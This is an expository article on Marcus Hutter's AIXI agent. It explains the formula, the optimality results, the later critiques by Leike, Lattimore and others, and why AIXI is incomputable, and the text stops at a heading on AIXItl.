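# Marcus Hutter's AIXI and the claim that it is the optimal universal agent

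## How AIXI joins Solomonoff induction to expectimax planning

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it initially knows nothing about. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter built it from two older theories. Sequential decision theory describes how an agent should act when it knows the odds of every outcome. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction is a method for predicting a sequence without knowing the odds, provided the observer cannot influence what comes next. AIXI is meant for the case neither theory covers, where the agent doesn't know the odds and its actions change what happens.

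Hutter set out the whole construction in a 62-page report in April 2000. A short version, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, followed on 16 December 2000 as a technical report of IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland. The two general theorems on AIXI's performance came later, in Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists that paper under the 2002 Conference on Computational Learning Theory in Sydney. Hutter's long introductory article, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is dated 17 January 2003. Springer published the hardcover of his book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 October 2004, with a copyright date of 2005.

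### Planning in a known environment

The agent and environment interact in cycles. In cycle k, the agent performs an action aₖ, and the environment then returns an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a limb movement as the action and a camera image as the observation. Rewards can be scarce. For example, a chess player might get +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one and 0 in every other cycle.

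The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward, given a history and an action.

Both rules may depend on the entire history, which makes the setting unusually general. Most work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, assumes that the environment's present state contains everything relevant to the future. Hutter instead treats the complete history as the state. As a result, no state ever occurs twice, so the agent can't just count how often an action worked in the same state before.

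Suppose for now that the agent knows the true environment, μ, and that its life ends after cycle m. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect. To maximize that total from cycle k onward, the agent chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1}r_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\cdot\mu(o_kr_k\dots o_mr_m\mid\text{history},\,a_k\dots a_m)$$

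The calculation starts at the last cycle, m, and works backward. For every history that could lead up to cycle m, the agent finds the expected reward of each possible action and takes the maximum. One cycle earlier, it adds these maxima to that cycle's reward, averages by summing over the environment's possible responses weighted by their probability, and again takes the maximum over its own actions. It repeats this step until it reaches the present cycle.

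The maxima and sums must alternate because the agent sees the environment's response in cycle k before choosing its action in cycle k+1. If all the maxima came before all the sums, the agent would commit in advance to a fixed list of actions, regardless of what it learned along the way.

This procedure is called expectimax. It resembles the minimax search of chess programs, but takes an average where minimax assumes the opponent's best reply. Hutter claims no novelty for it, writing of the chapter that derives it, "There is nothing remarkable in this section." He identifies the recursion with the equations that Richard Bellman published in 1957, with complete histories as the states. The resulting agent, which Hutter calls AIμ, is optimal in μ by construction, because the search covers all policies and returns one with the highest expected reward. If μ is computable and the numbers of actions,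 observations and cycles are finite, a computer could in principle carry out the search.

Expectimax planning requires knowing μ, the true distribution of the environment. One can write μ down for blackjack, but nobody can for driving a car in a real city. Hutter wanted an agent that could plan without being given μ.

### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff had dealt with the same gap in 1964 for pure prediction. An observer sees a string of bits and must guess the next one, knowing nothing about the source. Solomonoff's proposal was to consider every program that could have printed the string. One first chooses a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, to serve as the reference. A program p with a length of ℓ(p) bits then gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(p), which is the chance that a run of coin flips would spell out exactly that program. The universal prior ξ assigns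 to a string x the combined weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program has a weight of 1/1,048,576, so the first counts 1,024 times as much as the second before any data arrive. Hutter traces the idea to Epicurus, who taught that we should keep every explanation that fits, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

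To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the observer divides the weight of the programs that continue the string with a 1 by the weight of all the programs that have printed the string so far. It learns by permanently discarding every program that printed the wrong next bit, while the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Some programs halt or run forever without printing another bit, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than one. Hutter treats this as harmless because the probabilities can be rescaled.

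How good are the predictions? Suppose the bits really come from some computable distribution μ, and let K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, be the length of the shortest program that computes it. At each step one can take the difference between the probability that ξ assigns to the next bit and the true probability, and square it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of these squares over an endless sequence is finite. In the April 2000 report Hutter states the bound as

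$$\text{total expected squared error}\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+\text{constant}$$

where the constant depends only on the reference machine. (The December report has ln 2 · K(μ), twice as much, because there Hutter adds up the errors for both possible bits.)

For a source whose rules fit into 1,000 bits (125 bytes), the expected squared errors add up to no more than about 347 (half of 0.693 times 1,000), leaving the constant aside, however long the sequence runs. Each forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such forecasts is less than about 34,700. The bound sets no date by which they will end, so they could come early or be scattered over a very long stretch.

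The bound is easiest to understand when the source is a fixed computable sequence, such as the binary digits of π. The true probability of each next bit is then 1. If ξ gave the actual bit probability b, the error is 1 − b, and (1 − b)² ≤ −½ ln b for any b between 0 and 1. Hutter adds up these inequalities over all steps. The logarithms on the right add up to the logarithm of the product of all the b's, and that product is the weight ξ gives to the whole sequence. This weight is at least 2^(−K), because the shortest program for the sequence is one of the terms in ξ. The total squared error is therefore at most ½ ln 2 · K. A short program starts with a large share of the weight, so ξ can make only a few bad forecasts before that program dominates.

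### The AIXI formula

Hutter's step from prediction to action takes two changes. The first is to let the programs read. Instead of a program that prints a string by itself, he considers a program q that receives the agent's actions one by one and answers each with an observation and a reward. Such a program is a complete candidate environment. The second change is to put ξ, in this extended form, where μ stood in the expectimax formula. The name records the substitution: AIμ becomes AIξ, and AIXI is the same name without the Greek letter. Hutter's 2012 retrospective puts the result in one line, which amounts to

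$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\Bigl[\,\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U\text{ running }q\text{ on }a_1\dots a_m\text{ prints }o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The AIXI equation is best read from the inside out. At the far right, 2 to the power −ℓ(q) is the weight of a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long. A complete life of the agent consists of its actions a₁ to aₘ and its observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. For each possible life, the sum in front of the weight runs over the programs that produce exactly those observations and rewards when the reference machine U runs them on those actions. Cycles 1 to k−1 have already happened, so that part of each possible life is the actual history, and any program that contradicts it contributes nothing. AIXI learns only by excluding these programs, without a separate procedure for updating a model.

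The square bracket holds the reward that the agent would still collect in one imagined future. Multiplying this reward by the weight of the selected programs gives that future's contribution to the average. The sum over oₘrₘ adds up these contributions for every response the environment might give in the last cycle, and the maximum over aₘ picks the best last action. The dots stand for the same pair of operations in each earlier cycle. The outermost operation, arg max, returns the action itself rather than its value, and AIXI performs that action. A proper average would also require dividing by the total weight of the surviving programs, but omitting this step doesn't change any choice because the divisor would be the same for every action.

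The programs q are all deterministic, but together they can represent environments with real chance in them, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones, each with its own outcomes built in. Hutter also describes ξ directly as a Bayes mixture, a weighted average of probabilistic environments ν with weights of about 2^(−K(ν)). The two forms agree up to a constant factor.

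The convergence bound of ½ ln 2 · K(μ) also carries over, but it only guarantees that ξ's forecasts approach the truth for the actions the agent actually takes. As Hutter points out, there is no such guarantee for the actions it does not take, and an agent that chooses by comparing actions needs good forecasts for those as well. The bound therefore does not show that AIXI will come to act like an agent that knew μ from the start.

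### An example with two programs

As a simplified example, suppose that the history has eliminated all but two programs, although in reality infinitely many always survive. Program A has 2 bits and program B has 3, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, or 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling them to add up to one. The agent has two actions. "Left" gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, and "Right" gives 0 under A and 1 under B.

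With one cycle remaining, going left earns 0.5. Going right earns 2/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1 = 1/3 on average, so AIXI goes left.

With three cycles left, the result is different, and AIXI goes right first. A reward of 0 would rule out program B, and the agent would then do best by going left twice, for a total of 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A reward of 1 would rule out program A, and the agent would go right twice more, for a total of 3. The expected total is therefore 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 3 = 5/3. Going left first earns 0.5 and rules out neither program, and the best plan for the remaining two cycles has an expected reward of 1, for a total of 3/2.

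| Cycles left | Value of going left first | Value of going right first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 | 1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 5/3 |

The 2/3 that recurs in the last column is the expected reward per cycle for an agent that will by then know which program is true (2/3 · 0.5 + 1/3 · 1 = 2/3).

AIXI has no separate rule for exploration, unlike many learning programs, which may act at random in a fixed share of cycles. It goes right because the alternating sums and maxima include in its plan what it would do after each possible answer. An agent that had to fix all three actions in advance would get 3/2 from left, left, left and only 4/3 from right, left, left, and it would never explore. In the December 2000 report, Hutter concludes from this feature of the formula that most if not all problems of balancing exploration against exploitation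 vanish once the horizon is large enough or the prior general enough.

We can compute what "large enough" means in the example. If B is d bits longer than A, going right first has the higher expected reward exactly when more than 2 to the power d cycles remain. One extra bit requires more than two cycles, as in the table. With 20 extra bits, AIXI would need more than 1,048,576 remaining cycles to try right even once. With fewer, it would always go left, though going right might have given double the reward in every cycle. So planning does produce exploration, but how much depends on the program lengths and the horizon, neither of which comes from the environment.

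### What "parameter-free" leaves open

In the abstract of *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter describes the book's subject as "one parameter-free theory of an optimal reinforcement learning agent". AIXI is parameter-free in the sense that nobody has to tune it to a task, and it assumes only that the environment is computable. But its formula has no definite output until someone chooses the action and observation spaces, the reference machine U and the lifetime m, all of which Hutter lists himself.

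The action and perception spaces are the least troublesome. They must be finite to guarantee that a best action exists, and Hutter expects no bias if they are simple and large, such as the set of all 65,536-bit strings.

The reference machine determines how long each program is. If a translator of c bits lets one machine run the programs of another, switching between them lengthens no program by more than c bits, so Hutter says that AIXI depends only "slightly" on the choice of machine. The difference adds only a constant to the bound on prediction errors, but it can still change whether AIXI goes left or right. A difference of twenty bits moved the threshold for exploring past a million cycles, and on some other machine B is the shorter of the two programs. The choice of machine can therefore affect both AIXI's behavior and how well it does.

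Hutter calls the horizon AIXI's only nontrivial dependence. A fixed lifetime is the cleanest option, but the designer seldom knows it, since people tend to run a system for as long as its results are good. The designer could instead discount future rewards, multiplying the reward of cycle k by γ^k for some γ below one. Choosing γ still sets a horizon, however, since γ = 0.99 amounts to looking about 100 cycles ahead. The horizon could also grow with the agent's age. Hutter sees some appeal in this, since people of age k seldom plan for more than the next k years, but he is uncomfortable with building such a limit into the theory. In 2003 he favoured a discount of 2^(−K(k)), which falls so slowly that the effective horizon outgrows every computable function.

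An unlimited horizon would remove the parameter, but Hutter gives a counterexample. In it, every √l consecutive days of unpaid work entitle the agent to l days of paid holiday. An agent with 110 days to live works for 10 and then collects 100 rewards, the best possible result. An agent with longer to live should work longer first. With an unlimited horizon, it is always better to postpone the holiday, so the agent works forever and earns nothing. The same thing happens to an agent that knows μ, so ξ is not the cause. In both 2000 and 2003, Hutter left open whether any sufficiently large and simple horizon would do or whether the choice would turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system.

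## What the optimality results state

### What Hutter expected in 2000

The April 2000 report that introduced AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defines optimality but does not prove that AIXI meets the definition. Hutter calls an agent universal if its design does not depend on the true environment μ and it can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. A universal agent is "universally optimal" if no program can solve or learn significantly faster, measured in interaction cycles. Hutter writes "we expect AIξ to be universally optimal" and calls this the main claim. His grounds are that ξ's forecasts converge to μ's, that the agent AIμ is itself optimal, and that in sequence prediction no method learns much faster than Solomonoff's.

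That convergence holds only along the actual history. Hutter says that if ξ's error for untried actions were never more than a constant multiple of its error for the action taken, the share of AIXI's choices that are wrong would approach zero, at least with a bounded horizon. But he adds that some relevant environments lack this property.

The report also ranks agents by intelligence. One policy ranks at least as high as another if, after every possible history, its expected reward under ξ is at least as high. AIXI maximizes expected reward under ξ, so it comes first by definition. Hutter firmly believed that the ranking captures what people mean by intelligence, but he could not prove it because he had trouble even stating a theorem that would confirm it.

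No agent that starts without knowing its environment, including AIXI, can earn nearly as much reward in every computable environment as an agent that knows it from the start. Hutter's Heaven and Hell example shows why. Legg (2008) retells it with two unmarked doors in *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised. In environment L, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle and the right door to a reward of 0. In environment R, the rewards are swapped. The agent opens one door in the first cycle, and its later actions have no effect on its reward. An agent that knows which environment it is in always gets the maximum, while any other agent has to guess.

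Learning can be slow even where mistakes are reversible. Suppose that one of N buttons gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses it and the others give nothing. In the worst case, the agent presses all N − 1 wrong buttons first. Specifying the right button takes about log₂ N bits, so the number of errors can grow like 2 to the power K(μ), reaching about a million at 20 bits. Solomonoff's bound for prediction grows only in proportion to K(μ). Hutter concluded that no useful bound on AIXI's losses could depend on K(μ) alone, but he did not consider this a flaw in AIXI, since every agent without prior knowledge faces the same limit.

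### Pareto optimality

Two years later, Hutter proved a more modest property for every Bayes mixture. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in one. The proof rests on the fact that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

$$V_\xi^{p}=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V_\nu^{p},\qquad w_\nu>0$$

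The Bayes policy is the one that maximizes this average, and AIXI is the Bayes policy for the class of all computable environments. No other policy can do at least as well in every environment and better in one, because every weight is positive and that policy's average would then exceed the maximum.

In Heaven and Hell, let L have a weight of 2/3 and R a weight of 1/3, and let the agent live for ten cycles.

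| Policy | Value in L | Value in R | Average with weights 2/3, 1/3 | Average with weights 1/3, 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Right door | 0 | 10 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

The Bayes policy opens the left door. It is Pareto optimal, because the only way to do better in R is to do worse in L. But opening the right door is Pareto optimal for the same reason, and it becomes the Bayes policy if we swap the weights. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't determine which door to open. The choice depends on the weights, which the designer sets.

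Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent and also proved a "balanced" version. Switching from the Bayes policy to any other never produces weighted gains in some environments that exceed the weighted losses in the rest. In the example, switching to the right door loses 2/3 · 10 = 6.67 and gains 1/3 · 10 = 3.33. The balanced version rules out the right door, but only because it restates that the Bayes policy has the highest weighted average. It also allows large unweighted gains. With weights of 2^(−K), a policy that gives up one unit of reward in a 10-bit environment could gain up to 1,024 units in a 20-bit one.

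Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even one that always repeats the same action. Hutter's 2002 theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore remains true but doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. The proof constructs an environment in which a kind of rival must do worse. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions at some point in some history. A program can replay the history up to that point, then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse in this environment, so it can't be at least as good everywhere. This is the Heaven and Hell environment with the choice moved to a later cycle. It is computable even if the policy is not,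 because the program needs only one finite history and one action.

### A badly chosen reference machine

Changing the reference machine adds only a constant to the bound on prediction errors, but Leike and Hutter showed that no such guarantee exists for AIXI's behavior.

The main construction in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy π, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. A reference machine can be chosen that gives this environment about 99% of the total weight and shares the rest among all computable environments as before. The new mixture is as universal as the old one because every computable environment still has positive weight.

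While AIXI follows π, the punishing environment and ξ assign the same probabilities to observations, so nothing AIXI observes can change the 99% weight on the punishing environment. If we scale values to lie between 0 and 1, deviating from π has an expected value below 0.01. AIXI will therefore follow π for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does too, which is worse than random guessing.

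The two machines can be similar. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a 7-bit translator is enough for the dogmatic machine to run the ordinary machine's programs. A translator in the other direction needs roughly as many bits as it takes to describe π and the threshold of 0.01, plus a constant. Their similarity is hard to reconcile with Hutter's remark that AIXI depends only "slightly" on the choice of machine.

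Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime. The universal Turing machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with every possible string of bits, so that on average the actions have no influence on the rewards. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The 2000 ranking has the same problem. In 2007 Legg and Hutter turned it into a numerical score, which averages a policy's value over all computable environments using the universal weights. AIXI gets the top score if the scoring uses the same machine as AIXI. If the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

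Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in their theorems are unnatural. The theorems show that bad machines exist, but leave open whether AIXI would do well on an ordinary one. AIXI could be restricted to natural machines, but this would require a definition of "natural", and Leike and Hutter knew of none that worked. In 2010, Markus Müller had tried to derive one from the lengths of the translators between machines. He let each machine simulate others at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines. No such distribution exists. One could instead require short translators to and from a trusted machine, but someone would have to choose that machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the choice of prior as a reason why AIXI can fail to learn optimal behavior.

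### The self-optimizing theorem

The strongest positive result in Hutter's 2002 paper is a proof that if some policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments, then the Bayes policy for that class is too. A policy is self-optimizing for a class if, in every environment of the class, its average reward per cycle approaches that of the informed agent as the lifetime m grows.

The proof compares losses. Let a policy's loss in an environment be the reward it misses relative to the informed agent. Suppose that some policy loses at most Δ in every environment, so that its weighted average loss is also at most Δ. The Bayes policy has the highest weighted average value and therefore the lowest weighted average loss, which can't exceed Δ either. The true environment contributes its weight times its loss to this average, and no contribution is negative. Hence

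$$w_\mu\cdot\text{loss of the Bayes policy in }\mu\;\le\;\Delta,\qquad\text{so the loss is at most }\frac{\Delta}{w_\mu}$$

The bound on the Bayes policy's loss is three times the other policy's loss if the weight is 1/3, and about a million times that loss if the weight is 2^(−20). With the smaller weight, if the other policy loses 5 units of reward and the reward per cycle is at most 1, the bound guarantees nothing for the first five million cycles.

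Hutter's main application is to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the last observation and the current action. Hutter calls the process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, which means that the agent can recover from any mistake. A simple policy is self-optimizing in these environments. In a lifetime of m cycles, it acts at random for about m^(2/3) cycles, estimates how the environment responds, and then follows the best plan for that estimate. In a lifetime of a million cycles, it would explore for 10,000, or about 1% of the lifetime, and the error in its estimates would also be on the order of 1%, ignoring constants. The exploration share and the error both shrink like m^(−1/3), and for a finite class of such environments the Bayes policy converges at least this fast.

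This version needs a separate policy for each lifetime, which Hutter considered a weakness. A single policy is enough when rewards are discounted, but for ergodic processes Hutter's proof requires the ratio between successive discount factors to approach 1. A discount of 1/k² meets this condition because it makes the agent look further ahead as it ages, while the usual geometric discount fails it because its effective horizon never grows.

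The theorem's premise fails in the Heaven and Hell example. A policy that opens the left door averages 1 per cycle in L and 0 in R, while the informed agent averages 1 in both. A policy that chooses by coin flip has an expected average of 1/2 in each. No policy approaches 1 in both, however many cycles it runs. Since L and R are both computable, no policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments, and the theorem does not apply to AIXI.

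The discounted version is easier to satisfy because it compares the agent with the best possible behavior from its present situation. An agent in hell does not fall short, since even the informed agent would earn nothing there. But no policy is self-optimizing in this sense for the class of all computable environments either, and Leike and Hutter conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

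### Results for AIXI on smaller classes

The theorem covers only the Bayes policy whose mixture consists of the class in question. It therefore can't be applied to AIXI one class at a time, even though AIXI's mixture contains every computable ergodic process. Legg gives the class-specific agent a separate symbol and shows that it is self-optimizing for bandits (repeated choices between slot machines with unknown odds), for classification problems and, after some recasting, for repeated strategic games. In each case, the designer has to specify the kind of problem in advance.

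A Bayes policy for bandits assumes that trying another slot machine risks at most a few poor rewards. AIXI has no such assumption built in, so it also gives weight to programs in which trying another machine leads to hell. Leike and Hutter point out that, with a dogmatic prior, AIXI can stay forever on any slot machine that gives some reward. Without further assumptions about the reference machine, they could not show that AIXI succeeds in all bandit problems, all ergodic processes or all sequence prediction tasks.

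Hutter's 2005 book contains two results for AIXI itself. The first is that while AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, so it learns what its own behavior is worth but not whether other behavior would be worth more. The second is that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if its horizon is a single cycle, in which case no threat about the future can influence it. Legg adds that the best proven bound covers only deterministic computable sequences and is exponentially worse than Solomonoff's. He also reports a conjecture that AIXI does as well as Solomonoff's predictor, but the dogmatic prior later provided a counterexample for longer horizons and arbitrary reference machines.

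### Does AIXI learn to act optimally in the long run?

AIXI could be judged only on whether it eventually makes the best of the situation it is in, regardless of its early mistakes. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of this standard. Both use the difference, at each cycle, between the best value achievable from the current history onward and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this difference goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average difference over all cycles so far goes to zero in every environment of the class, which permits infinitely many mistakes as long as they become rare. An agent permanently trapped where no action can improve its reward meets both conditions in that environment, because the difference is then zero.

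Hutter conjectured in the book that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), and the result covers any Bayesian agent with fixed initial weights. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

The earlier example shows how this can happen. Going left gives a reward of 0.5, while going right gives 0 under program A and 1 under program B. With a discount of γ = 0.99, trying right once is worthwhile only if A is less than 100 times as probable as B. If B is seven bits longer than A, the ratio is 128, and the agent goes left. Going left reveals nothing, so the ratio stays at 128 and the agent goes left in every later cycle. Each decision maximizes expected reward given the weights, but the agent never learns which program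 is true.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can achieve strong asymptotic optimality, given any computable discount. Their argument uses two environments. In the first, "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0, so there must be a time after which a strongly optimal policy no longer chooses "down" for long stretches. The second is identical until that time, but afterward a long enough stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The policy never discovers the difference, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum. Being self-optimizing in the discounted sense is an even stronger requirement, so the premise of Hutter's theorem also fails for the class of all computable environments.

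The weak version is sometimes achievable. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that usually follows the best plan for the first listed environment consistent with its history, but occasionally acts at random in bursts that grow longer over time. With geometric discounting, this agent is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. They also proved that no policy is weakly optimal in all of these environments with a discount of 1/(k(k+1)). That discount satisfies Hutter's condition for ergodic processes, which geometric discounting violates. Which discount makes learning possible therefore depends on the class of environments, so a designer can't use that criterion alone to choose one.

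Randomness gets around the proof about "up" and "down". Because value is an expectation, an agent with a small probability of starting a long stretch of "down" loses little value at any given moment, but it will eventually complete such a stretch. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presented an agent with the full strong guarantee. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, a new kind of agent that attains a slightly weaker guarantee without modelling its environment. AIQI predicts the discounted reward that will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except in a small fixed share of cycles, when it acts at random.

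Kim and Lee proved that, with probability 1, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the optimum. The margin can't shrink to zero for a given agent because AIQI never stops exploring. The 2011 proof rules out any margin below 1/4 for AIXI. AIQI's guarantee requires that the class of predictors it learns from include the correct one, which depends on AIQI's own behavior. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. They also proved that AIQI, unlike a Bayes policy, can fail to be self-optimizing where a self-optimizing policy exists. If another agent generated the history, AIQI learns what actions were worth to that agent, which may differ from what they are worth to AIQI.

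Whether AIXI's refusal to explore is a defect depends on how dangerous the environment is. Leike and Hutter doubt that even weak asymptotic optimality is a good goal, since an agent can achieve it by walking into a trap, and the exploration it requires includes actions that the agent expects to lose it a great deal of reward. Suppose that "left" gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, but a single "right" leads to a reward of 0 forever. For a margin of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, Kim and Lee's theorem allows AIQI to act at random in one cycle out of 10,000. Half of these random actions are "right", so even if AIQI otherwise always goes left, it falls into the trap after about 20,000 cycles on average. From then on it counts as optimal, because no policy could get more reward there.

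## Why AIXI cannot be computed, and what Hutter offered instead

The optimality results compare agents only by reward, not by how much computation they need. AIXI needs more than any computer, however fast, can supply.

A computer can fail to solve a problem for three reasons, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the computation takes too long, as with perfect chess. A program that searched the whole game tree would eventually finish, and we would know when it had.

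Finding out whether a given program ever stops is harder. We can guess "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess is eventually right, but as long as it remains "no", we can't tell whether it is final. Computer scientists call such a problem limit computable: a program can produce guesses that settle on the right answer, or get as close to it as we like, but we may be unable to tell when they have done so.

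Whether a program will keep printing forever is not even limit computable. A program may print again after a year without output, or never print again after printing today, so no method of guessing is certain to settle on the right answer, even if it can keep revising its guess.

### Why ξ is incomputable

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how a computer can approximate ξ(x), the combined weight of all programs whose output begins with x, from below. The computer runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a program p, of length ℓ(p) bits, has finished printing x. The total never falls, and it converges to ξ(x). But at any moment some programs are still running without having printed x, and there is no general method for identifying the ones that never will. Suppose the total has reached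 0.30 and, for simplicity, only one program is still undecided, with a length of 5 bits. Then ξ(x) is 0.30 if that program never prints x and about 0.33 if it does.

A forecast of the next bit is the ratio of two such totals. This ratio can rise or fall as the totals grow, so a computer can't approach it steadily from one side. The forecasts are still limit computable, meaning that a computer can produce a series of estimates that converges to each one.

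The obvious method never finishes, and a diagonal argument rules out every other method. If a program could compute ξ's forecasts, a second program could use it to find the forecast for the next bit, print whichever bit has a probability of at most 1/2, and repeat this forever. The second program's output is computable, so ξ's forecasts must become accurate on it. If this second program is 1,000 bits long, ξ gives every opening stretch of its output a probability of at least 2^(−1000). But each bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so the first 1,001 bits together have a probability of at most 2^(−1001). These bounds contradict each other, so no program can compute ξ's forecasts.

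In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method of inductive inference. In its general form, the argument is that no predictor can be both computable and reliable on every computable sequence. Any program used in place of ξ will therefore be unreliable on some computable sequence.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whatever the reference machine. This needed a separate proof because choosing the better of two actions doesn't always require exact probabilities. Suppose that a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever once it does anything else. This environment has some positive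 weight w in the mixture. In it, AIXI learns that its own behavior earns nothing, so its estimate of that behavior's value eventually drops below w. But deviating is worth at least w, because the environment fits the entire history and would give the maximum reward after a deviation. AIXI would be passing up a better action, which contradicts its definition.

For any fixed lifetime, a program could contain a finite table of all AIXI's actions, but no general procedure can produce the right table for every lifetime.

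### Can a computer approach AIXI's action?

In April 2000, Hutter wrote that AIXI's action is "still approximable or computable in the limit". This means an algorithm can produce a series of trial actions that eventually arrives at the right one, but nobody can be sure when it has. He added that convergence is too slow for direct practical use. Fifteen years later, Leike and Hutter found that whether AIXI is computable in the limit depends on how one defines it and on whether one requires the exact best action.

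Ties between actions are one difficulty. In the earlier example with two programs, going left and going right are both worth exactly 1 when two cycles remain. A computer might estimate these values at 1.001 and 0.998, then at 0.9999 and 1.0001, and its preferred action could keep changing. If the true values differ at all, the estimates eventually separate and the choice settles. But no finite amount of computation can distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference. An agent avoids this problem if it accepts any policy whose value is always within a margin ε of the best. The margin can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little value.

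The other difficulty arises only with an infinite horizon. Hutter's 2005 definition takes the value for m cycles and lets m grow without limit. Some programs in ξ eventually stop producing output, and under this definition the rewards they gave before stopping are ignored. In an example adapted from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Another gives 0.01 and then nothing, but the environment continues forever. An agent that knows this environment and follows the 2005 definition chooses the 0.01. Applying the definition to ξ requires determining which programs produce output forever, and that problem is not limit computable. To fix this, Leike and Hutter count every reward the agent receives, whether or not the environment ends later.

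| Version of AIXI | Exact best action | Within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Not computable, perhaps limit computable | Limit computable |
| Infinite horizon, 2005 definition | Not limit computable on some reference machines | Not limit computable on some reference machines |
| Infinite horizon, every reward counts | Not computable, perhaps limit computable | Limit computable |

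"Perhaps" means that Leike and Hutter's bounds don't settle the case. So with a finite horizon, Hutter's 2000 statement is correct for nearly optimal actions and unsettled for exactly optimal ones. Leike and Hutter write in their abstract that AIXI "is not limit computable", but they prove this only for the 2005 definition with an infinite horizon, and only for certain reference machines.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, restates these results under a motto from Hutter: "I simply keep a few spare halting oracles around." A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program stops. A computer with one could compute everything that is limit computable, but that is not always enough to compute the 2005 version of AIXI.

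Being limit computable is also less useful than it sounds. A real computer has to stop at some point and use its current estimate. That makes it a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument it will fail on some computable sequence. When critics object that Solomonoff's method depends on the reference machine, its defenders reply that predictors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. When critics object that the method is incomputable, defenders point to computable approximations. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that they can't rely on both replies, because different computable approximations do not always converge.

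### AIXItl

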